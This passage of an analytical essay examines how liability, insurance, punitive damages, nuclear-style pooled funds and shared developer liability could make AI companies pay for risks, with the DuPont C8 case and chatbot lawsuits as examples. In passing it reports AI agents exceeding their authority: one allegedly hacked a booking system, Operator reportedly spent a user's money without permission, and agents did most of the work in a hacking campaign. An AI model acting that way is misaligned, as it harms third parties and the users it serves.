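Boomhower followed Texas producers before and after the change. According to an earlier working-paper version of the study, about 6% of them left the market immediately, mostly small firms that tended to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut oil production by about 4% on average. The largest 20% produced as much as before, which makes it less likely that something else, such as the oil price, caused the smaller firms' cuts. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater pollution, improved sharply.

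Both studies support the theory, but Boomhower's is more convincing because it shows how companies' behaviour changed when Texas closed the gap by requiring bonds. Those bonds were for tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the state had a fair idea of what it costs to plug a well. A bond for an AI catastrophe would have to be far larger, and the state would not have a similarly good estimate of the damage.

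AI also makes it possible to leave liability with someone who cannot pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that a court might have to divide responsibility among the developer of a model, the cloud provider, the company that adapted the model and the user who gave it a task. If most of the blame for a $1 billion harm falls on a start-up with $5 million, most of the damages will go unpaid, even though the developer of the underlying model could easily have covered them. Dividing responsibility is even harder when anyone can download the model.

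### Damages for near misses

A court cannot collect $5 trillion after a catastrophe, but it could collect a smaller sum earlier, when a less serious failure reveals the same danger. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes doing this with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with Weil on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host describes the typical case as one in which an AI system does relatively little harm but the evidence shows it could easily have done much more.

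Weil's idea comes down to something like the formula below, which is a simplification made here:

P = s × u × (H − A) ÷ c

P is the punitive award, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and A is again the most the owners can lose. u is the chance of the catastrophe, and c is the chance that a smaller incident of the same kind happens and leads to an award. s is the share of the catastrophic risk that precautions against the smaller incident would also remove, and Weil wants the award to depend heavily on s.

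Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $20 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing Ball's $5 trillion attack, and the same safeguards would prevent both (so s is 1). The owners can lose at most $800 billion, so nobody could make them pay for the remaining $4.2 trillion of harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance of that harm is an expected loss of $420 million. The court can collect only if the small accident happens, which has a 10% chance, so it awards ten times that $420 million, or $4.2 billion, on top of the $20 million in compensation.

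The company can pay $4.2 billion, so before release it expects to pay $420 million in punitive damages. It also expects to lose $80 million from the catastrophe itself. The total is $500 million, which equals society's expected loss, so in theory the punitive damages close the gap between the two.

American law would have to change before a court could do this. Punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and the award in the example is 210 times. Weil recognises that courts are unlikely to make such changes and would rather have legislatures act, although a constitutional limit would bind legislatures too.

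Somebody would also have to estimate u. If the true chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, the award should be $42 billion, and if it is 1 in a million, $42 million. A jury that hears two qualified experts disagree by a factor of a thousand has little basis for choosing a figure. The real incidents so far show how hard the estimate would be. Axios reports that an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes how Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, reportedly spent a user's money without permission. The same failure might have allowed much larger purchases, but those would still be far less serious than a catastrophe, and the size of the award would depend entirely on how likely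 a court thought such a failure was to cause one.

The proposal also gives companies a strong reason to keep small accidents out of court. A company facing a $4.2 billion award over a $20 million injury would willingly offer the victim $100 million to settle in secret, and the victim would have good reason to accept. The company might also fix the fault that causes small accidents while leaving the larger danger alone. Both responses would reduce c without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil would address the second by making the award depend on s, but a court would again have to estimate s.

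Finally, the formula works only if small accidents are more common than large ones. If the two were equally likely, the award would be $4.2 trillion, which the company also could not pay. With these figures, it could pay only if the small accident were more than five times as likely as the catastrophe. This seems plausible for ordinary hacking, where agents are likely to make many minor intrusions before a disastrous one. It is much less plausible for a danger that appears only once a system is powerful enough to do enormous damage.

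### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can also make an owner pay for the risk before any accident, through a yearly premium that a well-informed insurer sets according to that risk. At the chemical plant in the first section, spending $5 million a year on care cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion explosion from 2% to 0.5%. An insurer that covers the full $1 billion and just breaks even would charge $20 million a year without that care and $5 million with it. Spending $5 million on care saves the owner $15 million in premiums, so the owner chooses the level of care that is best for society, even with only $500 million to lose.

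The law has to make the owner buy the policy, because an owner who bought it voluntarily would be paying to insure strangers against losses the owner would never have to bear.

Now suppose the insurer cannot see what the owner spends on safety and charges everybody the same premium. The insurer pays for any explosion, so the owner gains nothing by spending on safety. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. In this example, it makes an explosion more likely than if the owner had no insurance. The uninsured owner, who expected to lose $400 million in an explosion, spent $2 million on safety and had a 1% chance of one, while the insured owner spends nothing and has a 2% chance.

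Whether compulsory insurance reduces harm therefore depends on how much insurers know and what they do about it. Trout lists their tools: they can leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect, make safety practices a condition of cover, or refuse to pay for gross negligence. They can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. Car insurers, for example, set up a joint institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. (Requiring a company to hold a minimum amount of assets is an alternative, and may be better than insurance when the company mainly controls how likely an accident is rather than how bad it would be.)

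Trout thinks insurers can improve safety most for large accidents that hurt third parties, where customers exert little pressure and managers are most prone to wishful thinking. For frontier AI, he wants a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine mistakes. Ideally, one specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, which would own it together as a mutual. A single insurer can't lose customers to a laxer rival, and it benefits from any safety research it pays for. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because the company would still bear the risk. He says none of this is likely unless lawmakers require it. His employer insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research.

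In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a less hopeful lesson from cyber insurance, probably the closest existing market. Cyber insurers have had trouble working out which precautions prevent attacks, partly because attackers keep changing their methods. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurance could even make it harder to learn from an attack. Insurers often steered a hacked customer to a lawyer, who ran the investigation in a way that kept its findings out of court. Sometimes the lawyer told the technical experts not to write a report, so the insurer didn't learn what had gone wrong either.

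Trout accepts that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide information or comply only superficially. He argues that this would happen less if developers had to pay for harm regardless of fault, because evidence of carelessness would then matter less in court. That seems right about the legal incentive, but it doesn't help an insurer work out which safeguards are effective. According to a 2026 opinion piece in Fortune, insurers also have no trusted third party to evaluate catastrophic AI risks. If so, insurance would need outside checks before it could be effective, and could hardly replace them.

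Insurers can run out of money too. The entire American property and casualty insurance industry has roughly $1 trillion of capital to absorb unexpected losses of every kind, so it could not promise to pay $5 trillion. A policy that covered, say, $20 billion would raise the amount at stake in Ball's example from $800 billion to $820 billion, and the precaution would be worth about $4.1 billion a year instead of $4 billion. For a start-up with $5 million in the bank, the same policy would greatly strengthen the incentive to take precautions. Compulsory insurance might therefore do much to stop small firms from taking risks at other people's expense. For the largest developers, the main benefit would be the insurer's inspections, because these companies have more money of their own than any insurer is likely to offer them.

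### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers have so far moved away from AI risk as much as towards it. Many American businesses buy a standard general liability policy, often with wording from the Insurance Services Office. Since January 2026, the Office has offered insurers two optional clauses, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48. According to Red Dog Security's *Who Pays When It Breaks*, a security newsletter, these allow an insurer to exclude bodily injury, property damage or personal injury that results from the output of generative AI. A business with such a clause in its policy has to find separate cover, which barely exists, according to the newsletter.

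Some insurers specialise in AI, including Trout's employer, and Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts growth in cover for AI agents and cybersecurity. But insurers are keenest to cover risks with many small and fairly predictable claims. Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophes, and those are the risks for which the possible loss of their own assets gives owners too little reason to take care.

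Cyber insurance may not cover an attack like Ball's. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against roughly 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company estimated that AI agents had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. A similar campaign that succeeded on a national scale could leave the victims without insurance, even if their policies had no exclusion for AI.

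The Institute for Law & AI recommends combining several of the repairs: strict liability for some AI harms, mandatory insurance for certain uses, and broader punitive damages for catastrophes that nobody will insure. This division makes sense, but it leaves the largest risks to broader punitive damages, the remedy American courts are least ready to apply.

### How nuclear operators share the bill

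Nuclear power faced the same problem in the 1950s. No insurer would fully cover the worst accident a reactor could have, and companies did not want to build reactors without that coverage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now runs until 2065. The present system has two layers of funding for damages and a cap on total liability.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each American nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance, the amount required since January 2024. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, including those not involved. Each can owe about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% towards legal costs, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and the Act leaves Congress to decide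 how to compensate the remaining victims.

The scheme offers victims more compensation than most single operators could, and after a serious accident they can receive it without a dispute over who was at fault. But it has never been severely tested. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and no accident has ever reached the second layer. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion, including clean-up and decommissioning. The American fund would cover less than a tenth of the cost of an accident that size.

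Price-Anderson deters less than the $16 billion suggests. If an operator with one reactor causes a disaster, it pays its insurance premium and about $166 million towards the shared fund, the same as a one-reactor operator that had no part in it. The limit therefore protects the owners even if their company could have paid much more. They still lose an expensive plant, which is a strong reason to avoid a meltdown, but that loss doesn't depend on how much harm the neighbours suffer. Much of the remaining pressure comes from government inspectors and from the operators, who inspect one another.

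Under the Act, the industry accepted a common fund in exchange for a limit on its liability. AI developers have also shown an interest in limits. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from liability, then withdrew its support in May 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). A legal limit below the company's assets caps the penalty on a careless developer just as a smaller A would.

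### Making AI developers answer for each other

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, keeps the common fund but has no such limit. If a frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He takes the idea from the American funds that collect money from insurance companies to pay the customers of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

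Suppose five developers are each worth $800 billion, and one of them causes Ball's $5 trillion attack. That developer pays everything it has, and the other four must pay the remaining $4.2 trillion. Together they have only $3.2 trillion, so all five go bankrupt and $1 trillion of the damages is still unpaid.

Under the arrangement, the responsible company can still lose no more than $800 billion, but its four competitors now have a reason to care what it does. The precaution that halves a 1% risk is worth $4 billion a year to the company's own owners and now another $16 billion to the other four companies, for a total of $20 billion of the $25 billion it is worth to society. If the competitors could insist on the precaution, or pay for it, the scheme would close most of the gap.

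Friedman gives reasons to think that developers who share liability would try to reduce the risk of harm. They could agree on safety standards and independent audits, share tools for keeping AI systems under control, or insure one another on condition that each meets certain requirements. A developer that invents a good safety tool currently has little reason to give it away, but under shared liability it would benefit whenever a competitor used the tool. Friedman suggests that the statute exempt this cooperation from competition law.

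A company may take more risks if its competitors pay for part of the damage. Friedman's answer to this moral hazard is that competitors should have to pay only after the responsible company has nothing left, so its owners gain nothing from the arrangement. He also notes that the public already bears the excess loss, and that competitors are in a much better position to object. His reply is convincing as long as the rule takes everything from the responsible company first. But he considers exceptions for companies that are too useful to close, and each exception would bring back some of the moral hazard.

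It is harder to see how the competitors would influence one another. AI developers guard their methods and would fear exposing them to inspectors from four rivals. Each rival gains only $4 billion a year from the precaution, so it might leave the effort to the others. A rival might also exaggerate a danger to slow down a competitor. The suggested formula for dividing the bill raises a separate problem, because it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which reflect a developer's size more than its care. Two companies of the same size would owe the same amount, even if only one had spent heavily on safety.

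A government would also have to enforce the bill. In the example, that would mean closing the country's entire frontier AI industry, four-fifths of which had done nothing wrong, during a national emergency. Developers could reasonably doubt that any government would do this. Shared liability is more believable for a $1 trillion catastrophe, for which the four innocent companies would owe $50 billion each and survive. Like the other repairs, it works best when the harm is only moderately larger than what one company can pay.

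### When nobody is left to sue

Some harms that AI researchers worry about would exceed any of these sums. An essay on AI liability in Noema magazine points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, or over a catastrophe that left no working courts. Even a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance. US government agencies value the prevention of one death at more than $13 million when they assess safety rules, which puts a million deaths at over $13 trillion.

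Extinction also differs in kind from very large damages. According to a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), it would end all future human welfare, so even a small probability of it deserves great weight. For extinction, H in the expected penalty formula is larger than any sum a court has ever considered, but q, the chance that the company has to answer for the harm, is zero.

A company's owners would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil grants that this gives them a reason to be careful, but people do not feel the loss of everyone else as they feel the loss of their own lives. Some people accept a small chance of dying in exchange for enormous wealth. An owner who did so here would be accepting the same chance on behalf of eight billion others.

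Insurance does not help with the risk of extinction, even though the company pays the premium in advance. An insurer charges for a risk because it may have to pay a claim, and after extinction there would be no claims. Covering extinction would therefore add nothing to the premium, and a competitor could undercut any insurer that charged extra for it. Shared liability fails because the other developers would be gone too. A fund like the one for nuclear accidents would also be gone, along with everybody entitled to money from it.

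Near-miss damages are the only one of these repairs that could still work, because a court could collect them before the catastrophe. They would need an early accident that pointed to the larger danger, a victim who sued instead of settling, and a jury able to put a monetary value on the end of civilization. If a system's first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, the company never pays anything. A legislature could charge developers for the risk in advance by setting a tax or a compulsory insurance premium. But a public body would then have to judge how dangerous a system is before its release, and if it can do that, it can also forbid the release.

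## Harms that are widely spread, delayed or hard to trace

Companies could afford to pay for many of the harms they cause, but the victims never claim compensation. Harm that falls on many people in small amounts, or that takes decades to appear, mainly lowers q, the chance that the company has to answer for it. If the law does not treat the harm as an injury, D (damages and fines) is zero.

### From an injury to a payment

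To get compensation, a victim has to notice the loss, work out who caused it and decide that a claim is worth the trouble. The victim then has to prove the cause in court, having sued before the legal deadline and while the company still exists. Suppose a company's carelessness costs a million people $200 each. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the victims who got through the previous step.

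| Step | Share who get through | Victims left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the loss | 50% | 500,000 |
| Identify the company | 40% | 200,000 |
| Find the claim worth bringing | 25% | 50,000 |
| Prove the cause | 50% | 25,000 |
| Sue in time a company that still exists | 80% | 20,000 |

Only 2% of the victims collect, so the company expects to pay $4 million for $200 million of harm. It would therefore turn down a $10 million precaution that would prevent all of the harm. None of the steps to collecting looks hopeless for victims, but fixing just one doesn't help much. If every victim noticed the loss, the company would expect to pay $8 million, which is still less than the precaution costs.

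Causation is especially hard to prove when the harm is an illness with other possible causes. American courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the plaintiff's injury. Suppose 10 people in every 100,000 normally get a certain cancer, and a leak raises the number to 14. The leak caused four of the 14 cases, but nobody can tell which four. Each patient can show only a 29% chance that the leak caused the cancer, so all 14 lose. If the leak had raised the number to 25, each patient could show a 60% chance, and the company might have to pay all 25, including the ten who would have fallen ill anyway. The rule can therefore make a company pay too much, but it can also let a company pay nothing if its pollution only slightly raises a common risk.

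### Multiplying the damages

The textbook remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q, which here is 50. Each of the 20,000 victims whose claims succeed would receive $10,000 instead of $200. The company would pay $200 million, equal to the harm it did, so it would buy the $10 million precaution.

Multiplying damages works less well if the 2% is the chance that the harm is discovered at all. The company then usually pays nothing, but one time in 50 all one million victims sue and the multiplied damages come to $10 billion, which many companies could not pay.

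American courts can award punitive damages on top of ordinary damages, and they base these awards on how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) likewise finds no good reason to require morally reprehensible or intentional conduct for punitive damages when a defendant has escaped liability before, even by luck. Under the present rules, a careless company with a 2% chance of being found liable will probably owe only ordinary damages if it is found liable.

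A multiplier of 50 would also far exceed the single-digit ratio that the US Supreme Court usually allows. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), a case over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Court capped punitive damages in maritime cases at the amount of compensatory damages. It based this limit on the median ratio in samples of past verdicts, a method that *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticises as lacking a sound scientific basis. A median of past awards also does not show how often the defendant in a new case would have escaped liability. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the case, although the multiplier is meant to make up for those people's missing claims.

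Some of this caution is reasonable. A jury would have to estimate how many victims never sued, which is hardest when the harm is hard to trace. If the true q is 10% and the jury assumes 2%, the company pays five times the harm. Higher damages also give a company more reason to hide what it has done, and successful concealment lowers q further.

### Class actions and public enforcement

A class action lets a few victims sue on behalf of everybody with the same complaint. If a million people each lose $200, hardly any of them would hire a lawyer, but a lawyer who could earn a share of $200 million has good reason to take the case. The other victims need not have noticed their loss, so it may be enough for one person to find the cause.

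Somebody still has to find the harm and prove it. A court must also agree to try the claims together, which is more likely when a million customers paid the same unlawful fee than when thousands of people have different diseases after different exposures. The lawyers usually pay the costs until they win, so they prefer cases that are quick and fairly certain.

Regulators and state attorneys general can act without waiting for a victim. They can demand documents, and they can often fine a company for breaking a rule without proving what each person lost. This avoids several steps in the table. But an agency has to know where to look, and the fine may be much smaller than the harm. If the agency catches half of all offenders and fines each $5 million, a company that does $200 million of harm faces an expected fine of only $2.5 million.

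### DuPont and C8

DuPont, the American chemical company, could easily have paid for a precaution against its pollution. For decades, almost nobody outside the company knew there were grounds to sue. From 1951 to 2013, its Washington Works plant in West Virginia used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon. By 2003, the plant had released over 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the Ohio River, the air and landfills. C8 does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct what DuPont's managers knew and what the pollution was worth to the company.

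DuPont's chief toxicologist found by the early 1960s that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers. In 1981 3M, which supplied the chemical, told DuPont about a study in which exposed rats had young with eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with C8 while pregnant, and two had defects of the same kind. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant, and the samples contained C8.

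The heads of DuPont's business units met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it but reduce the emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and DuPont more than doubled its production.

The documents do not prove that anyone consciously decided to make people ill. A memo from the meeting recorded a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure was not a health hazard, and Shapira and Zingales accept that the size of the danger was uncertain. But the managers avoided learning more. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued."

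In 1984 they refused to install an incinerator as a precaution. It would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales converted these and the other sums to 1984 dollars.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using C8 | About $1.1 billion |
| Harm to health, on a deliberately low estimate | $369 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont paid up to 2017 | About $100 million |
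| Building and running the incinerator | About $19 million |

The health estimate covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaves out all environmental damage. Even so, the harm is almost 20 times the cost of the incinerator, so society would clearly have been better off with it. The owners, however, had to compare the incinerator's $19 million cost with a $100 million loss multiplied by the chance of being caught and punished. On these figures, polluting was cheaper for them as long as they thought that chance was below 19%.

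DuPont's penalties were worth only $100 million in 1984 because the company paid them so late. Its known fines and settlements total over $1.1 billion, but the largest, $670 million for the claims of about 3,500 people, came in 2017. Safe government securities paid 9.8% a year in 1984. At that rate, DuPont could have covered the 2017 payment by setting aside about $31 million in 1984. If all the penalties had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have paid only if the chance of punishment was below 7.4%.

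The 19% figure is rough. It assumes that the incinerator would have prevented every later penalty, although C8 was already in the ground and the water. If it had prevented only half of them, the threshold would have been about 38%. A lower discount rate would have given future penalties more weight and lowered the threshold. The calculation is also a reconstruction, and Shapira and Zingales do not know what probability DuPont's managers had in mind.

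They argue that the chance of a successful case against DuPont was probably below 19%, because the case depended on four pieces of luck. The Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died, found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection. Bilott obtained unusually candid emails written by DuPont's own lawyers. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a toxin claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And Bilott's team spent $70 million from a settlement on a health study instead of paying it out, offering residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview. About 65,000 people took part, and an independent panel used the results to link C8 to six diseases. If each piece of luck had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

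The unlikely series of events that exposed DuPont is weaker evidence that companies could expect to hide risks than it seems, because almost any series of events looks unlikely when its details are listed afterwards, and DuPont might have been caught in another way. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let chemical companies report risks late without facing full penalties. They sent in 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. A manager in 1984 could therefore see that companies routinely withheld such information and got away with it.

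Lawsuits, regulation and reputation all depended on information that DuPont controlled. A company lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about C8, and in 1994 the recipients of one memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding. Victims could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of. Shapira and Zingales suspect that if DuPont had lined the landfill next to the Tennants' farm, people might still not know about C8.

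Regulators had the same problem. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and most of the evidence on C8 was in DuPont's files. The company reported the chemical under several different names. When it found C8 around the plant above its own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. It also hired two former senior EPA officials to deal with regulators. The EPA eventually collected $16.5 million from DuPont for its failure to report.

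DuPont's reputation suffered little, partly because the people it harmed were not its customers. The local press depended on DuPont's advertising, and members of the Tennants' church shunned them for suing the area's biggest employer. By the time national newspapers took an interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. In the coverage they searched, Shapira and Zingales did not find the names of the business heads who made the decision.

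C8 belongs to a large family of chemicals called PFAS, and the bills for these have kept growing. In 2023 three companies that had inherited DuPont's businesses agreed to pay $1.185 billion to American public water systems, and 3M agreed to pay over $10 billion. Discounted at 9.8% a year, the $1.185 billion was worth another $31 million in 1984. Adding it lowers the threshold from 19% to about 14%. This overstates the change, because the settlement covers water supplies across the country, most of which an incinerator in West Virginia would not have protected. The later settlements therefore hardly alter the decision DuPont faced. They may matter more to managers who handle PFAS today and know that lawyers and regulators are looking, but they matter much less to a company with a new chemical that outsiders know nothing about.

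Shapira and Zingales would make delay less profitable by charging companies more interest on late damages. Many American states limit this interest, and most courts do not compound it. If courts charged compound interest at roughly the company's borrowing rate, the company would save little or nothing by waiting. But it would still gain by hiding the harm completely, so Shapira and Zingales also want large rewards for employees who expose pollution.

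### Harms that involve an AI model

The million victims could also have lost their $200 to a thief who used an AI model to steal their bank passwords. They would notice the missing money, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that such victims may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. The developer may have a record of what the thief typed, which is more than DuPont's neighbours had. But the victims would need a reason to ask for it, and the developer would have no record if the thief downloaded the model and ran it privately.

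Even a victim who identifies the model may face several companies, each of which can argue that someone else's change or missing safeguard caused the loss. A victim with a $200 claim can hardly afford the experts needed to work out which company is responsible, and a court may also find that the thief's crime, not the model, was the legal cause. Courts often excuse a manufacturer when they consider the misuse of its product unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that AI developers will find it hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, since many have publicly acknowledged the danger of serious misuse.

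Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, notes that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without examining the software. A court can infer much less from a stolen password, because it looks the same whether or not a model helped to steal it. Ryan Calo, another law professor, expects courts to require proof that an AI company was careless, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The victim would then also have to find out how the company tested and monitored its model.

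The law does not recognise other harms as injuries at all. If AI-generated falsehoods swing an election or make people distrust accurate news, the damage to society may be enormous, but an ordinary voter has no physical injury or financial loss to sue over. D in the formula is then zero, so a damages multiplier has no effect, however large it is. A public enforcer can impose a fine only if a legislature has made the conduct illegal. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that the courts can deal with such harms and suggest that regulation could require precautions against them.

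Public enforcement is more promising when an incident is known. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in at Hugging Face. They can investigate it under existing privacy, consumer-protection or computer-crime laws.

### The chatbot suits

Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm have got much further, largely because the victims' families could find the conversations. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for some of them. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others without publishing the terms. The settlements may have compensated the families, but no court decided whether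 the chatbot caused her son's death.

The suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Axios counted a dozen in August 2026, over deaths, mental distress and other harm that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October. One of them concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to his parents, a conversation about ending his life took place at around 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, 23 days before he died. Few people harmed by a chemical in their water could identify the product and the time of exposure this precisely.

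Causation is still in dispute in two lawsuits over ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. The company denied responsibility and said that if ChatGPT had played any part, his misuse of it was to blame, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes these allegations as unproven and says the case has joined a coordinated group of claims over GPT-4o, the model she used.

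Chat logs can sometimes help people other than the user link a harm to a chatbot. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, citing the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. She could make the connection because the crime was serious enough that people examined what the suspect had typed. Nobody would make a similar search if a chatbot left a million people slightly more anxious or worse informed. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to the total harm, and a developer that responds only to lawsuits will concentrate on dramatic injuries with a clear record.

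### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some steps in a compensation claim easier. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and replaces rules from 1985, under which it was uncertain whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

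The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. This could greatly help a family that knows what a chatbot wrote but not how the developer trained or tested it.

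Several companies can be liable for the same damage, including the supplier of a defective component, such as an AI model inside another company's app. The victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. For injuries that are slow to appear, the directive allows claims up to 25 years after the product reached the market. By comparison, DuPont made its largest payment to C8 victims 33 years after the 1984 meeting.

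The directive doesn't help people who never learn that a product harmed them, and it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to an election or purely financial losses, so even if all million victims of the password thief could prove which model he used, it would not entitle them to their $200.

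## Competition between companies and the incentives of managers

Even if courts and insurers made a company's expected penalty equal to the harm it could do, the company would take the right amount of care only if its managers compared that penalty with the cost of precautions and acted on the result. Competition can make precautions too expensive. Managers may also never learn of the danger, or may have left by the time the company has to pay.

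### Research that rivals can copy

Some precautions require research, which a company may not fund if most of the benefit would go to its competitors. If a new way of testing AI models cost $100 million to develop and saved each of five developers $40 million in expected penalties, it would save them $200 million in total, so the research would be worth doing. But no single developer would spend $100 million to save $40 million, and once one of them had the method, the others could copy it. A developer could keep its method secret, but then its competitors' models would stay as dangerous as before.

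Trout argues that much AI safety research is a public good of this kind. Companies must pay for it before they make any sales, and its results are ideas, which spread more easily than machinery. More competition makes the problem worse, because each company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Companies do refine methods that also improve their products, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, but they have less reason to look for entirely new designs that would be safer by construction. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to be a higher priority, though the survey measured their opinions, not company spending.

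### The value of being first

Delay is also expensive when the first company to release a product can take most of the market. Boeing developed its 737 MAX under this kind of pressure from Airbus, and Trout thinks AI developers feel it strongly. A start-up that loses money every month may worry more about falling behind this year than about a lawsuit over a rare disaster. Trout also cites studies, including one of airlines, in which companies with thin profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries.

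This invented example shows how two companies can end up taking a risk that neither wants. They compete for a market worth $100 billion in profit. If they move at the same speed, they split the profit equally, but if only one skips some testing, it arrives first and gets 80%. Each company that skips testing has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the market for both. The table gives their expected profits in billions of dollars.

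| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| A hurries | A 64, B 16 | A 32, B 32 |

If B is careful, A can raise its expected profit from $50 billion to $64 billion by hurrying. If B hurries, A can expect $32 billion by hurrying and only $16 billion by being careful. The same is true for B, so both hurry. Each then expects $32 billion instead of the $50 billion it would expect if both were careful, and the chance of a disaster is 36%. The table excludes all harm to outsiders.

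A penalty could change this if the company at fault had to pay more than $80 billion on top of its lost profit, because a 20% chance of paying would then outweigh the most either company could gain by hurrying. But a company whose only asset was its share of this market could not pay, because the disaster would have made that share worthless.

Companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes avoid rushing, since each can punish the other for hurrying by hurrying next time. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, and it fails if a single race decides everything. A promise to be careful is hard to keep when rivals haven't made the same promise, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

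### A race with more than two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so safety slows a team down. The winner's system causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − s.

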